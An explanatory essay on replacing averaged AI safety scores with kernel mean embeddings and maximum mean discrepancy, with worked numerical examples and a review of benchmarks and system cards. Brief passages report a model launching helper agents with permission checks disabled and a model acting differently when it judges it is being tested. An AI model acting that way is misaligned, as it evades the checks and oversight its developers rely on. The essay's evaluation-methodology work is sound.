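# Kernel mean embeddings in place of averaged scores in AI safety evaluation reports

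## Averaged safety scores and the failures they can hide

A kernel mean embedding represents a whole probability distribution as one point in a space of functions. The distance between two such points measures how much the distributions differ. Statisticians use these embeddings to test whether two sets of data come from the same source. They might also be useful in AI safety for summarizing how a language model behaves when people ask it for something dangerous.

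Developers and testing bodies usually summarise how safely a model behaves with an average score over a set of test prompts. Both the average and the obvious alternative, the median, can look good even when a small share of the model's responses, or its responses to a few particular prompts, break the rules badly. An evaluator could instead report a kernel mean embedding of the responses to each prompt. Nobody appears to have published a study that tests whether this replacement reveals more failures, so the case for it rests on theory and on experiments with related aims.

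### From a set of prompts to a score

A safety evaluation starts with a finite set of prompts, which the evaluators write themselves, buy from contractors or generate with another model. They send each prompt to the model under test and record one response, or a few. Each response is only one sample, because language models choose their words partly by chance and can refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. A judge, either a person or another language model, then scores each response for safety, as pass or fail or on a scale. The evaluators report the average score.

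Rare failures are hard to find in large part because the judge's score is a guess. Responses are "unlabelled at the instance level" when nobody has a trusted verdict on each one. The evaluators may have only a judge's opinion, or they may have a label for a whole group. For example, they may know that a thousand responses came from a model with a known fault, but not which responses show it.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a large working example. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how several language models act as a jury and classify every response as violating or non-violating, while people rate a small percentage of the responses to check the jury. The designers expect the jury's mistakes to add more uncertainty to the scores than the choice of prompts or the randomness of responses. They designed the jury to miss as few violations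 as possible and accepted a high rate of false alarms.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is a real failure, and a judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. Among 100,000 responses, it would flag 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the safe responses. The measured failure rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and would rise only to about 1.2% if the true rate doubled.

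### Two models with the same average

An error-free judge scores responses from two hypothetical models on a scale from 0 (a serious violation) to 1 (entirely safe). Model A scores 0.95 on every response, while Model B scores 1 on 95% of its responses and 0 on the other 5%.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Median score | 0.95 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.22 |
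| Lowest score | 0.95 | 0 |
| Share of responses scoring 0 | 0% | 5% |

A and B have the same mean score. The median ranks B higher, even though B commits a serious violation in 5% of its responses and A never does. B's failure rate could rise to 49% without changing its median.

However, the example depends on graded scores. If the judge had returned pass or fail with a cut-off at 0.5, A would have passed every time and B 95% of the time, so their averages would have differed. The average of pass/fail verdicts is one minus the observed failure rate, which reflects how often failures occur but not how bad they are or which prompts produce them.

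Pass/fail scoring is also the norm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) use the proportion of passes or failures as their main or only measure. The benchmarks typically report that proportion without a confidence interval. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they chose. The 174 that don't distinguish severity can count a tasteless joke and a usable recipe for a weapon as one failure each.

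### Failures spread thin and failures in clusters

Model B's 5% failure rate could arise in different ways. The per-prompt failure rate p(x) is the probability that a response to prompt x is a failure, and the overall failure rate is the average of p(x) over all prompts. In one version of B, every prompt has a p(x) of 5%. In another, one prompt in twenty has a p(x) of 100% and the rest have a p(x) of 0%. Both versions contain tail failures, meaning failures that are rare across responses or confined to a few prompts.

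Scores therefore vary for two reasons: prompts differ from one another, and responses to the same prompt differ by chance. A standard identity splits the total variance of a score s accordingly. With m(x) for the mean score on prompt x,

Var(s) = Var[m(x)] + E[Var(s | x)].

The first term is the variation between prompts, and the second is the average variation among responses to one prompt. The total is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for both versions of B. All of it is within prompts when every prompt fails 5% of the time, and between prompts when one prompt in twenty always fails and the rest never fail.

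A 5% average failure rate may come from a few prompts that always fail or from a small chance of failure on every prompt. In the first case, a user who finds one of the bad prompts succeeds on every attempt, and the developer has a specific fault to look for. In the second, no prompt stands out, but a user who keeps repeating any refused request will get through after twenty attempts on average. Evaluators have to sample each prompt more than once to distinguish these cases, because with one response per prompt, both produce about one failure for every twenty prompts.

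### What repeated sampling found

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. None of them is near the frontier in late 2026, but the question here is more about the testing method than the models. The prompts, about 225 of them, came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark that takes its risk categories from government regulations and company policies. The categories are nested in levels, and Broadwater drew five prompts from each third-level category.

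A shallow run imitated ordinary benchmarking, with three responses per prompt at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. At 0 a model should in principle give the same response every time, but small numerical differences in the computation can change it in practice. In 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three responses failed. The mean failure rate was 14.4%, raised considerably by one model that failed 31.9% of the time, while the other three failed between roughly 7% and 11% of the time. Clustering was already visible at this depth, since a small group of pairs produced most of the failures and several prompts failed three times out of three.

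The deep run used the same prompts and models, with 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8. Many prompts that had looked safe failed intermittently. On some, a model sometimes refused and sometimes complied, although the prompt and settings were the same. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 responses. Models with similar benchmark-style scores differed by up to a factor of two in their failure rates, and the ranking of the models changed.

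A prompt with a failure rate of 10% has a 73% chance of showing no failure in three independent responses, and about a 0.5% chance in fifty. But Broadwater reports that estimated failure rates rose with the number of responses before they settled, and concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. This is hard to accept, because if every response to a prompt has the same chance of failing, as the paper assumes, the expected share of failures is the same in three responses as in a hundred. The number of prompts with at least one recorded failure does grow. On that reading, shallow testing estimates the average failure rate about correctly but misjudges individual prompts.

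The twofold differences also need careful interpretation, because some of the gap between benchmark score and failure rate may come from the scoring rule rather than the extra samples. AIR-BENCH gives half marks to an intermediate outcome, so a model with 10% half-mark responses and a model with 5% outright violations both average 0.95, similar to the example of A and B. Broadwater acknowledges that benchmark score and failure rate are not directly equivalent. Five prompts per category is also a small sample for comparing categories.

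A preliminary experiment on Gemma alone tested whether lowering the temperature would eliminate the failures. With 100 responses per prompt, the failure rate fell a little, from about 7.6% at temperature 1.0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 5.5% at 0.

A single average can also hide large differences between subjects, even without repeated sampling. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, wrote ten safety policies, generated 25 adversarial prompts for each, and had an AI judge pass or fail the responses of 20 commercial models. Scores in this test varied more by subject than by model. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, a spread of 34 points, while averages by subject ranged from 24.3% for privacy and impersonation to 95.7% for misinformation, a spread of 71 points.

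Part of that spread may reflect differences in how hard the prompts were. Contreras's sample misinformation prompts include a question about whether NASA staged the moon landing, which most models can easily answer safely. Each subject also has only 25 prompts, so one failed prompt changes a model's score by four points. The study can show that a model is weak on privacy, but a failure that affects one privacy prompt in 200 would most likely not appear in such a small sample.

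### What evaluation reports print now

AILuminate goes furthest towards a single figure. It covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to specialised advice, and computes the percentage of responses that the jury marks as violating. Ghosh and colleagues then turn this percentage into one of five grades. "Excellent" requires at most 0.1% violating responses. The other four grades compare the model's violation rate with that of a reference, the worse of the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A model is graded "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference's, "Good" if it is between half and 1.5 times the reference's, "Fair" if it is higher than that but below three times, and "Poor" otherwise.

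Such a grade is coarse. Two models can both be "Good" even though one violates the rules nearly three times as often as the other. The suppliers spread their prompts evenly over the 12 hazards, so a model that fails 12% of the time on one hazard and never elsewhere has the same overall rate, 1%, as a model that fails 1% of the time on every hazard. The separate grades for each hazard would expose that difference, but not a cluster of failures within a hazard. The benchmark's designers also warn that the error band around a result can span more than one grade.

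Developers publish their own evaluations in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model, and these are much less compressed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for challenging prompts, users under 18, attempts to talk the model out of its rules (jailbreaks), instructions hidden in outside material, and deception of users, among other things. Within an evaluation, though, the result is still often given as a rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for instance, reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the rate doesn't show whether the remaining 8.5% are the same few requests getting through every time or an occasional lapse on all of them. Six days after it published the card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed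 failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Similarly, Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and of needless refusals of benign ones. The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains a different kind of summary. A judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10 for a given trait, and the card reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or higher. One such trait is evaluation awareness, meaning that the model internally treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. cheema (2026) recounts in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the share was 43%, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, and finds the card's wording confusing and its disclosure incomplete. One advantage of reporting a share instead of a mean is that low scores on other transcripts cannot cancel a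 high one, but a share also counts a 6 and a 10 the same.

System cards sometimes list rare behaviours one by one. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 commentary on those models' system card, highlights that Mythos 5.1 launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled, at a rate below 0.01%. Present reports can therefore show tail failures that somebody has already found and described.

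### Why the single number survives

Evaluators report a single number mostly for practical reasons. Ghosh and colleagues want their grade to help people without technical training make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. A purchasing officer cannot easily base that decision on 12 hazard profiles and a list of unusual transcripts. A single number also lets a developer compare this month's model with last month's.

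Averages are also used because they are easy to estimate. With 1,000 independent responses, the standard error on a failure rate of 5% is about 0.7 percentage points, while the same responses might contain no example of a failure that happens once in 10,000. If the verdicts are pass/fail and the prompts resemble real use, the average is also what is needed to predict how many failures will occur in a million requests.

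Test prompts seldom resemble real use. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in practice. They illustrate the method with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 95.1% of requests for hateful content and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, but people ask for sexual content about forty times as often. The formula therefore gives roughly 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries for hateful content and 9 per 1,000 for sexual content, more than a hundredfold difference. (The paper prints 1.2 per 1,000 for sexual content, which does not follow from its inputs.) The method still assumes that the model refuses everyday requests at the same rate as benchmark requests, so it is more useful for showing how averages can mislead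 than for forecasting.

"Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI" (Burnell et al., *Science*, 2023) argues that aggregate scores give too little insight into how a system behaves and that researchers should make results available for each instance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes a sharper argument about safety: a system can perform excellently on average and still have rare, severe failures, and when the possible losses have a long tail, the mean does not summarise the failures people worry about. Navaie considers the 0.1% of cases that failed more informative than a benchmark score of 99.9%.

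How far to accept this depends on the failure. The commentary on the Mythos card separates understandable failures, whose rate should not be zero, from failures where every instance is a problem. Refusing a harmless question is surely an understandable failure, and a rate describes it well enough. Giving working instructions for a nerve agent is a failure of the second kind, so a reader needs to know whether it happened even once, on which prompt, and what the response contained.

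Reports could meet part of the complaint by printing a failure rate for every prompt, a severity for every failure, and an interval around each. These figures would all still come from a judge's scores, and a judge scores only what someone has asked it to look for. Yu and colleagues class 170 of their 210 benchmarks as tests for risks that researchers had already identified and verified. The responses contain far more information than the scores. A summary computed directly from the responses would not need a list of risks in advance, provided it kept enough of the distribution for a handful of strange responses to change it noticeably.

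## How a kernel represents a whole distribution of responses

While a judge scores each response separately, a kernel gives each pair of responses a number that measures how similar they are. An evaluator can use these similarities to summarise the full range of a model's responses to a prompt without deciding in advance what counts as a failure.

### From a response to an average feature

Take a single prompt and write Y for the model's response to it, which varies by chance. The evaluator first chooses a form in which to compare responses. They can leave each response as a string of characters, use a text encoder to turn it into a response vector (a list of perhaps a thousand numbers), or replace it with a judge's score. One kernel for strings counts the substrings that two texts share. For vectors and scores, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

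k(y, y') = exp(−‖y − y'‖² / (2σ²)),

where ‖y − y'‖ is the distance between the two. The kernel equals 1 when the responses are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls.

A kernel is a measure of similarity that is symmetric and "positive definite", which means that for any responses y₁, …, yₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs is never negative. Suppose an AI judge rates responses a and b as 0.9 similar, b and c as 0.9 similar, a and c as 0 similar, and each response as 1 similar to itself. If a, b and c are given the numbers 1, −1 and 1, the sum is 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, so these plausible ratings are not a kernel. An evaluator therefore can't just ask a language model how similar two responses are and put the answers into the formulas below.

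If the condition holds, every response y has a feature φ(y), a list of numbers such that k(y, y') is the inner product of φ(y) and φ(y'), which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For a score s, the kernel (ss' + 1)² expands to 1 + 2ss' + s²s'², which is the inner product of (1, √2·s, s²) and (1, √2·s', s'²). We can compute the kernel directly from the scores without writing out these lists. This shortcut, called the "kernel trick", is essential for the Gaussian kernel, whose list is infinite, with one entry for every power of s.

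*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016), a review of the field, describes the standard way to handle infinite lists, which is to let the feature of y be the function k(y, ·). This function takes any response t and returns its similarity to y. Weighted sums of such functions, together with their limits, make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A Hilbert space is a space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, in which lengths and angles are defined.

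The kernel mean embedding of the model's responses is their average feature:

μ = E[k(Y, ·)].

With n sampled responses y₁, …, yₙ, the usual estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ k(yᵢ, ·).

μ(t) is the average similarity between the text t and the model's responses. Suppose an evaluator asks for dangerous instructions ten times and gets nine refusals and one set of instructions. Any two refusals have a similarity of 0.9, and a refusal and the instructions have a similarity of 0.1. At a new refusal, μ̂ is (9 × 0.9 + 0.1)/10 = 0.82. At the instructions, it is (9 × 0.1 + 1)/10 = 0.19. If all ten responses had been refusals, these values would have been 0.9 and 0.1, so the one failure raises μ̂ at the instructions by 0.09.

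The average exists whenever the expected value of √k(Y, Y) is finite. This always holds for the Gaussian kernel, because the similarity of a response to itself is 1. Some distributions have no embedding under kernels that can grow without limit, as Simon-Gabriel, Barp and colleagues (2020) explain in *Metrizing Weak Convergence with Maximum Mean Discrepancies*. Safety scores between 0 and 1 cover too small a range for this to be a problem.

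Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace the mathematics of kernel mean embeddings to a 1978 thesis by Guilbart, which machine-learning researchers largely overlooked. Berlinet and Thomas-Agnan's textbook *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces in probability and statistics* (2004) includes a chapter on measures, the general class that includes probability distributions. The method became popular in machine learning after *A Hilbert Space Embedding for Distributions* (Smola, Gretton and colleagues, 2007) presented it as a way to compare two distributions without estimating either one's density. Smola and colleagues acknowledged that representing distributions as points in a Hilbert space was not new. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) introduced the statistical tests that most later applications use. The embedding is now standard background, covered in the opening chapter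 of preliminaries in *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (Liu, Mackey and Oates, 2026).

### The distance between two models

Embeddings are points in a space with lengths, so it is possible to measure how far apart two of them are. This distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a model P with embedding μ_P and a model Q with embedding μ_Q,

MMD² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩,

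where the angle brackets stand for inner products. Each inner product of two average features is an average of inner products of single features, and those are values of the kernel. Let Y and Y' be independent responses from P, and Z and Z' independent responses from Q. Then

MMD² = E[k(Y, Y')] − 2E[k(Y, Z)] + E[k(Z, Z')].

The squared distance is therefore the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between them. If P and Q are identical, a response from P is on average as similar to one from Q as to another from P, so the terms cancel.

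To estimate this from samples, an evaluator averages the kernel over pairs of responses. Gretton and colleagues give a version that omits comparisons of a response with itself. With a Gaussian kernel, those comparisons always equal 1, however varied the responses are, so including them biases the estimate upwards. The corrected estimate is right on average but can be slightly negative when the two models are nearly the same. With 1,000 responses from each model, it requires about two million kernel values, which a computer can calculate quickly once it has the response vectors.

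The name "maximum mean discrepancy" (MMD) comes from an equivalent definition. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's average over P's responses and its average over Q's, among all functions in the kernel's space with length at most 1. Each function can be thought of as a possible judge that scores responses, and the MMD is then the gap between the two models' average scores under the judge that separates them best. The limit on length excludes judges whose scores change too abruptly between similar responses.

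### How much of a distribution survives

Kernels differ in how much information they retain about a distribution. For scores, the linear kernel k(s, s') = ss' gives the embedding μ(t) = E[S]·t, which depends on the distribution only through its mean. An evaluator who chose this kernel would still be comparing average safety scores, because the MMD between two models would be the difference between their averages.

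The degree-two polynomial kernel (ss' + 1)² has the embedding

μ(t) = 1 + 2E[S]·t + E[S²]·t²,

so it retains the mean and the mean square, and therefore the variance. That is enough to separate models A and B, whose scores have the same mean but different variances. It's not enough in general. Suppose that, out of every 90 responses, model C scores 0.8 on 45 and 1 on the other 45, while model D scores 0.9 on 80, 1 on nine and 0 on one. Both have a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01, so their degree-two embeddings are identical, even though D commits a serious violation once in 90 responses and C never does. Higher degrees retain more moments (averages of higher powers of the score), but for any fixed degree there are still different distributions that share an embedding.

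A Gaussian kernel separates C and D, with an MMD² of about 0.031 at a width of 0.2. It is a characteristic kernel, which means that different distributions always have different embeddings, so an MMD of zero means that two distributions are the same. The Laplace kernel, which uses the distance where the Gaussian uses the squared distance, is also characteristic.

With a characteristic kernel, no failure, however rare, can disappear entirely from the embedding, but this is a weak guarantee. For example, a kernel that equals 1 when two texts are identical and 0 otherwise is characteristic on any finite set of texts. Its embedding is the list of each text's probability, as Smola and colleagues point out for the general case. Under this kernel, a refusal with one comma moved is as different from the original as a working recipe for a nerve agent. Long responses almost never repeat word for word,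 so nearly every pair of sampled responses would have a similarity of 0, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing from them. The useful information comes from how the kernel scores texts that are similar but not identical.

The Gaussian kernel has a related weakness, which is easiest to describe with waves. For kernels that depend only on the difference between y and y', one can write

MMD² = ∫ |F_P(ω) − F_Q(ω)|² w(ω) dω,

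where F_P(ω) is the average, over P's responses, of a wave with frequency ω, and w(ω) is a weight that the kernel determines. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2008) proved that such a kernel is characteristic exactly when its weights cover the whole range of frequencies. They also warned that characteristic kernels can still have difficulty telling some distributions apart from finite samples. In a longer paper, Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) showed that distributions lie close together in the embedding space when they differ at high frequencies, that is, in fine detail.

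For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the weight at frequency ω is proportional to exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is never zero but shrinks quickly as ω grows. At a width of 0.2, a pattern that repeats once across the range of scores from 0 to 1 has 45% of the maximum weight, while one that repeats five times has about three billionths of the maximum. A larger width reduces both weights further. *Consistent Kernel Mean Estimation for Functions of Random Variables* (2016) notes that the Gaussian kernel loses no information at any width, but that all distributions start to look the same as the width grows because their embeddings all approach the constant function 1.

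### Models A and B again

Model A always scores 0.95, and model B scores 1 or, 5% of the time, 0. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.2, 2σ² is 0.08, and the similarities between the three possible scores are

- k(0.95, 1) = exp(−0.0025/0.08) = 0.96923
- k(0.95, 0) = exp(−0.9025/0.08) = 0.00001
- k(1, 0) = exp(−1/0.08) = 0.000004.

Two responses from A always have the same score, so the average similarity within A is 1. Between A and B it is 0.95 × 0.96923 + 0.05 × 0.00001 = 0.92077. Two responses from B both score 1 with probability 0.9025 and both score 0 with probability 0.0025. Otherwise their similarity is practically nil, so the average within B is 0.90500. Therefore

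MMD² = 1 − 2 × 0.92077 + 0.90500 = 0.0635.

With the linear kernel, all three averages are 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the MMD² is 0.9025 − 2 × 0.9025 + 0.9025 = 0. The Gaussian embedding distinguishes the two models even though their average scores are the same.

However, very little of the 0.0635 comes from B's failures. The MMD² between A and a perfect model, which scores 1 on every response, is 2 − 2 × 0.96923 = 0.0615. Removing all of B's failures would therefore reduce its squared distance from A only from 0.0635 to 0.0615. Most of the distance comes from the harmless gap between scores of 0.95 and 1, which affects nearly all responses, while the serious violations affect only one in twenty.

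The result is worse if the evaluator takes the perfect model as the reference distribution, meaning the declared set of responses against which they compare each model. B's squared distance from it is 0.05² × 2 = 0.005, about a twelfth of A's. A report that ranked models by this distance would place B, with its 5% of serious violations, well ahead of A, which has none. Changing the width does not reverse the order:

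| Width σ | MMD² between A and B | MMD² between A and perfect | MMD² between B and perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.0050 |
| 0.2 | 0.0635 | 0.0615 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

With u = 1/(2σ²), A's squared distance from the perfect model is 2(1 − exp(−0.0025u)) and B's is 0.005(1 − exp(−u)). A's is larger for every positive u. When the kernel width σ is large, the two distances are almost equal, because a very wide Gaussian kernel behaves like a scaled-down linear one, and A and B have the same mean.

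The embedding therefore contains the difference between A and B, but the distance between embeddings (the MMD) is a poor guide to which model is more dangerous, because it measures the size of the difference and not its direction or moral importance. An evaluator has to extract more specific information from an embedding to learn anything about safety.

### An embedding as a store of averages

The space takes the word "reproducing" in its name from a simple rule. For any function f in the space, the inner product of f with the feature of y is the value of f at y:

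⟨f, k(y, ·)⟩ = f(y).

Averaging both sides over the sampled responses gives

⟨f, μ̂⟩ = (1/n) Σ f(yᵢ).

The inner product of any function f in the space with the estimated embedding is therefore the sample average of f. An ordinary evaluation stores only the average of the judge's score, while an embedding stores the average of every score in the space, including scores that nobody has thought of yet.

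Suppose a developer publishes an embedding in March and researchers describe a new kind of harmful response in June. The researchers could collect examples, label them, and train a classifier with the same kernel. The classifier would have the form f = Σ αⱼk(tⱼ, ·), where the tⱼ are the training texts and the αⱼ are weights. Its average over the model's March responses is Σ αⱼμ̂(tⱼ), which requires only the values of the published embedding μ̂ at the training texts, so nobody would have to query the old model again or reread its responses. The classifier might still be inaccurate. And because the result is an average, a rare failure will affect it noticeably only if f is close to zero on ordinary responses and large on the failures.

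The rule covers only functions in the space, and some of the quantities that matter most for tail failures are averages of functions outside it. For example, the share of responses scoring below 0.5 is the average of a step function, equal to 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. Functions in a Gaussian kernel's space are smooth, so the step is not among them. A steep, smooth slope can approximate it, but the error in an average read from μ̂ can be as large as ‖f‖ · ‖μ̂ − μ‖, the length of f times the sampling error of the embedding, and steeper slopes have greater length. Still, Muandet and colleagues report a 2014 result by Kanagawa and Fukumizu showing that, for Gaussian kernels on ordinary numerical data and under certain conditions, one can recover moments and the probabilities of intervals from an estimated embedding.

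Quantiles take more work. To find the score that 1% of responses fall below, an evaluator must estimate the share of responses below many thresholds and find the threshold where that share reaches 1%. The worst score is harder still, because it isn't the average of any function. If a perfect model begins to score 0 once in a million responses, its lowest possible score drops from 1 to 0, while its embedding at width 0.2 moves by about 1.4 millionths. *Kernel Quantile Embeddings and Associated Probability Metrics* (2025) proposes replacing the average of each function with its quantiles. Its main theorem shows that, under mild conditions, the quantiles of all functions of length 1 in the space determine the whole distribution.

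These limits apply only to a reader who has the embedding without the responses. The estimate μ̂ is a sum over y₁, …, yₙ, so the most direct way to store it is to keep those responses along with the kernel. Anyone who has them can sort them by score, count those below a threshold and read the worst one. But a reader may receive only a compressed form, such as the random Fourier features that Muandet and colleagues describe. This method replaces each response with the values of a fixed number of randomly chosen waves and averages them across responses, so a few hundred or a few thousand numbers approximate μ̂ however many responses there are.

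A reader cannot turn the embedding back into text. The average of several responses' features usually doesn't match the features of any single response, so there is usually no "average response" to print. To recover a distribution from its embedding, the methods that Muandet and colleagues review search a chosen family of distributions for the member with the closest embedding. This is feasible for mixtures of bell curves but much less so for paragraphs of English.

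### When a histogram is enough

For a one-dimensional score, a kernel mean embedding achieves little. A histogram of A's scores has one bar at 0.95, and a histogram of B's has a tall bar at 1 and a short one at 0. A table of quantiles would list a first percentile of 0.95 for A and 0 for B. A reader without mathematical training can see from either display that B sometimes fails completely, but cannot see this from an MMD² of 0.0635. Smola and colleagues mention an older diagnostic for one-dimensional data, the q-q plot, which sets the quantiles of two samples against each other and shows where they differ.

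Using a different distance doesn't make a single number adequate either. The earth mover's distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where each movement is the share of responses moved times the distance they move. Between A and B it is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Half of this comes from the failures, which is a much fairer division than the Gaussian kernel's. But the earth mover's distance from any model to the perfect one is 1 minus the model's average score, so reporting it would add no information beyond the average.

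A distribution over pass/fail verdicts has only one unknown, the failure rate, so every characteristic kernel on verdicts yields some function of that rate. Applying a kernel to the existing scores would therefore add nothing for the many benchmarks that rely on such verdicts.

The case for embeddings depends on responses for which no adequate score exists. A histogram is impractical for these responses. If an encoder turns each response into a vector of 1,000 numbers and an evaluator divides the range of each number into only two bins, the histogram has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells, nearly all of them empty. Estimating a probability density in so many dimensions is hard for the same reason. The embedding avoids this problem because it requires only similarities between pairs of responses, which an evaluator can compute for vectors of any length or for raw strings.

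The trouble with A and B reappears here, though. Suppose a model's refusals have an average similarity of 0.9 to one another, and an update makes it give dangerous instructions in one response out of ten. The instructions have a similarity of 1 to one another and 0.1 to the refusals. The MMD² between the old and new versions is 0.1² × (1 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.017. Now suppose a different update leaves the model safe but makes its refusals longer and more apologetic, so that they have a similarity of 0.9 to one another but only 0.6 to the old ones. The MMD² is 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.6, about 35 times as large. A harmless change of tone across all responses can therefore produce a much larger MMD² than a dangerous change in a few.

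The obvious remedy is a kernel that gives refusals of every style a similarity close to 1. Smola and colleagues consider it an advantage of the method that users can specify which properties of a distribution matter for their problem. In safety evaluation this is also a burden, because an evaluator who decides that the presence of instructions matters and tone does not has begun to define failure, which summarizing the raw responses was supposed to make unnecessary. Evaluators cannot avoid this decision, though it is less specific than writing a scoring rule for every hazard and may cover failures that no rule anticipated.

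Which differences between responses the kernel can detect depends largely on the text encoder. A Gaussian kernel on response vectors is characteristic for distributions of vectors, but it is characteristic for distributions of texts only if the encoder never assigns two different texts the same vector. If an encoder places a polite refusal very close to the same refusal with a working recipe in its fourth paragraph, their similarity will be close to 1, and a model that produces the recipe will have almost the same embedding as one that doesn't.

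## Combining the embeddings of many prompts

The embedding μₓ describes a model's responses to a single prompt x, but a safety evaluation may contain thousands of prompts. An evaluator with m prompts needs a way to combine m embeddings. The simplest way is to pool all the responses, but this brings back the problem that embeddings were meant to solve.

### Pooling is another average

The pooled embedding is the embedding of all responses together, without regard to their prompts. If each prompt contributes the same number of responses, then

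μ_pooled = (1/m) Σₓ μₓ,

because the average over all responses is the average of the prompts' own averages. With a characteristic kernel, the pooled embedding determines the overall distribution of responses, but not which prompt produced which response.

Suppose two new models, C and D, each answer 100 prompts, and every response scores 1 (safe) or 0 (a failure). Model C fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Model D always fails on one prompt and never fails on the other 99. C's embedding is 0.99·k(1,·) + 0.01·k(0,·) on every prompt. D's is k(0,·) on the bad prompt and k(1,·) on the rest. Averaged over the 100 prompts, both embeddings equal 0.99·k(1,·) + 0.01·k(0,·), so no choice of kernel k can separate C from D after pooling.

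Pooling loses less when the evaluator embeds the response text, because a response often reveals what the prompt was about. D's failures would all concern one subject, while C's would be spread over many. This helps only if the text encoder preserves the subject, and short refusals tend to look alike whatever the request was.

We can compare models C and D with a reference that is safe on every prompt, using a Gaussian kernel so narrow that k(0, 1) is practically zero. On a prompt with failure rate p(x), the model's embedding differs from the reference's by p(x)(k(0,·) − k(1,·)), so the MMD² is 2p(x)². For C this is 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 on every prompt. For D it is 2 on the bad prompt and 0 elsewhere, so the average over prompts is 0.02.

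| Distance from the all-safe reference | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled MMD² | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Average per-prompt MMD | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Average per-prompt MMD² | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Largest per-prompt MMD² | 0.0002 | 2 |

The second row shows that keeping the prompts apart isn't enough. Without the square, the distance on each prompt is √2·p(x), and its average is just the overall failure rate times √2. Squaring before averaging gives concentrated failures more weight. In general, if δₓ is the model's embedding minus the reference's on prompt x, and δ̄ is the average of these differences, then

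(1/m) Σₓ ‖δₓ‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + (1/m) Σₓ ‖δₓ − δ̄‖².

The left side is the average per-prompt MMD², and the first term on the right is the pooled MMD². The last term measures how much the differences vary across prompts, much as the between-prompt variance does for scores. It is zero for C and 0.0198 for D.

However, different models can still have the same average per-prompt MMD². A model that fails 10% of the time on every prompt gets 0.02, the same as D, although it fails ten times as often. If D's one bad prompt were among 10,000 instead of 100, its average would fall to 0.0002, the same as C's. The largest per-prompt value would still be 2, but with few responses per prompt, the largest of many estimates may be mostly noise.

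### A kernel that never compares different prompts

The same average comes out of a single embedding if the evaluator embeds pairs, each consisting of a prompt and a response. The usual kernel for pairs is a product, h(x, x')·k(y, y'), where h measures the similarity of two prompts. The squared distance between the model's embedding of pairs and the reference's is

(1/m²) Σₓ Σₓ' h(x, x') ⟨δₓ, δₓ'⟩.

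Suppose h is 1 when the two prompts are the same and 0 otherwise. All the terms that involve two different prompts vanish, which leaves

(1/m²) Σₓ ‖δₓ‖² = (1/m) × [(1/m) Σₓ ‖δₓ‖²].

The expression in brackets is the average per-prompt MMD², so this prompt-matching kernel gives that average divided by m. The results for C and D are 0.000002 and 0.0002. Dividing by m doesn't change the ranking of models on one set of prompts, but distances from sets of different sizes can't be compared unless the evaluator multiplies each by its own m. At the other extreme, if h is 1 for every pair of prompts, the formula gives the pooled MMD².

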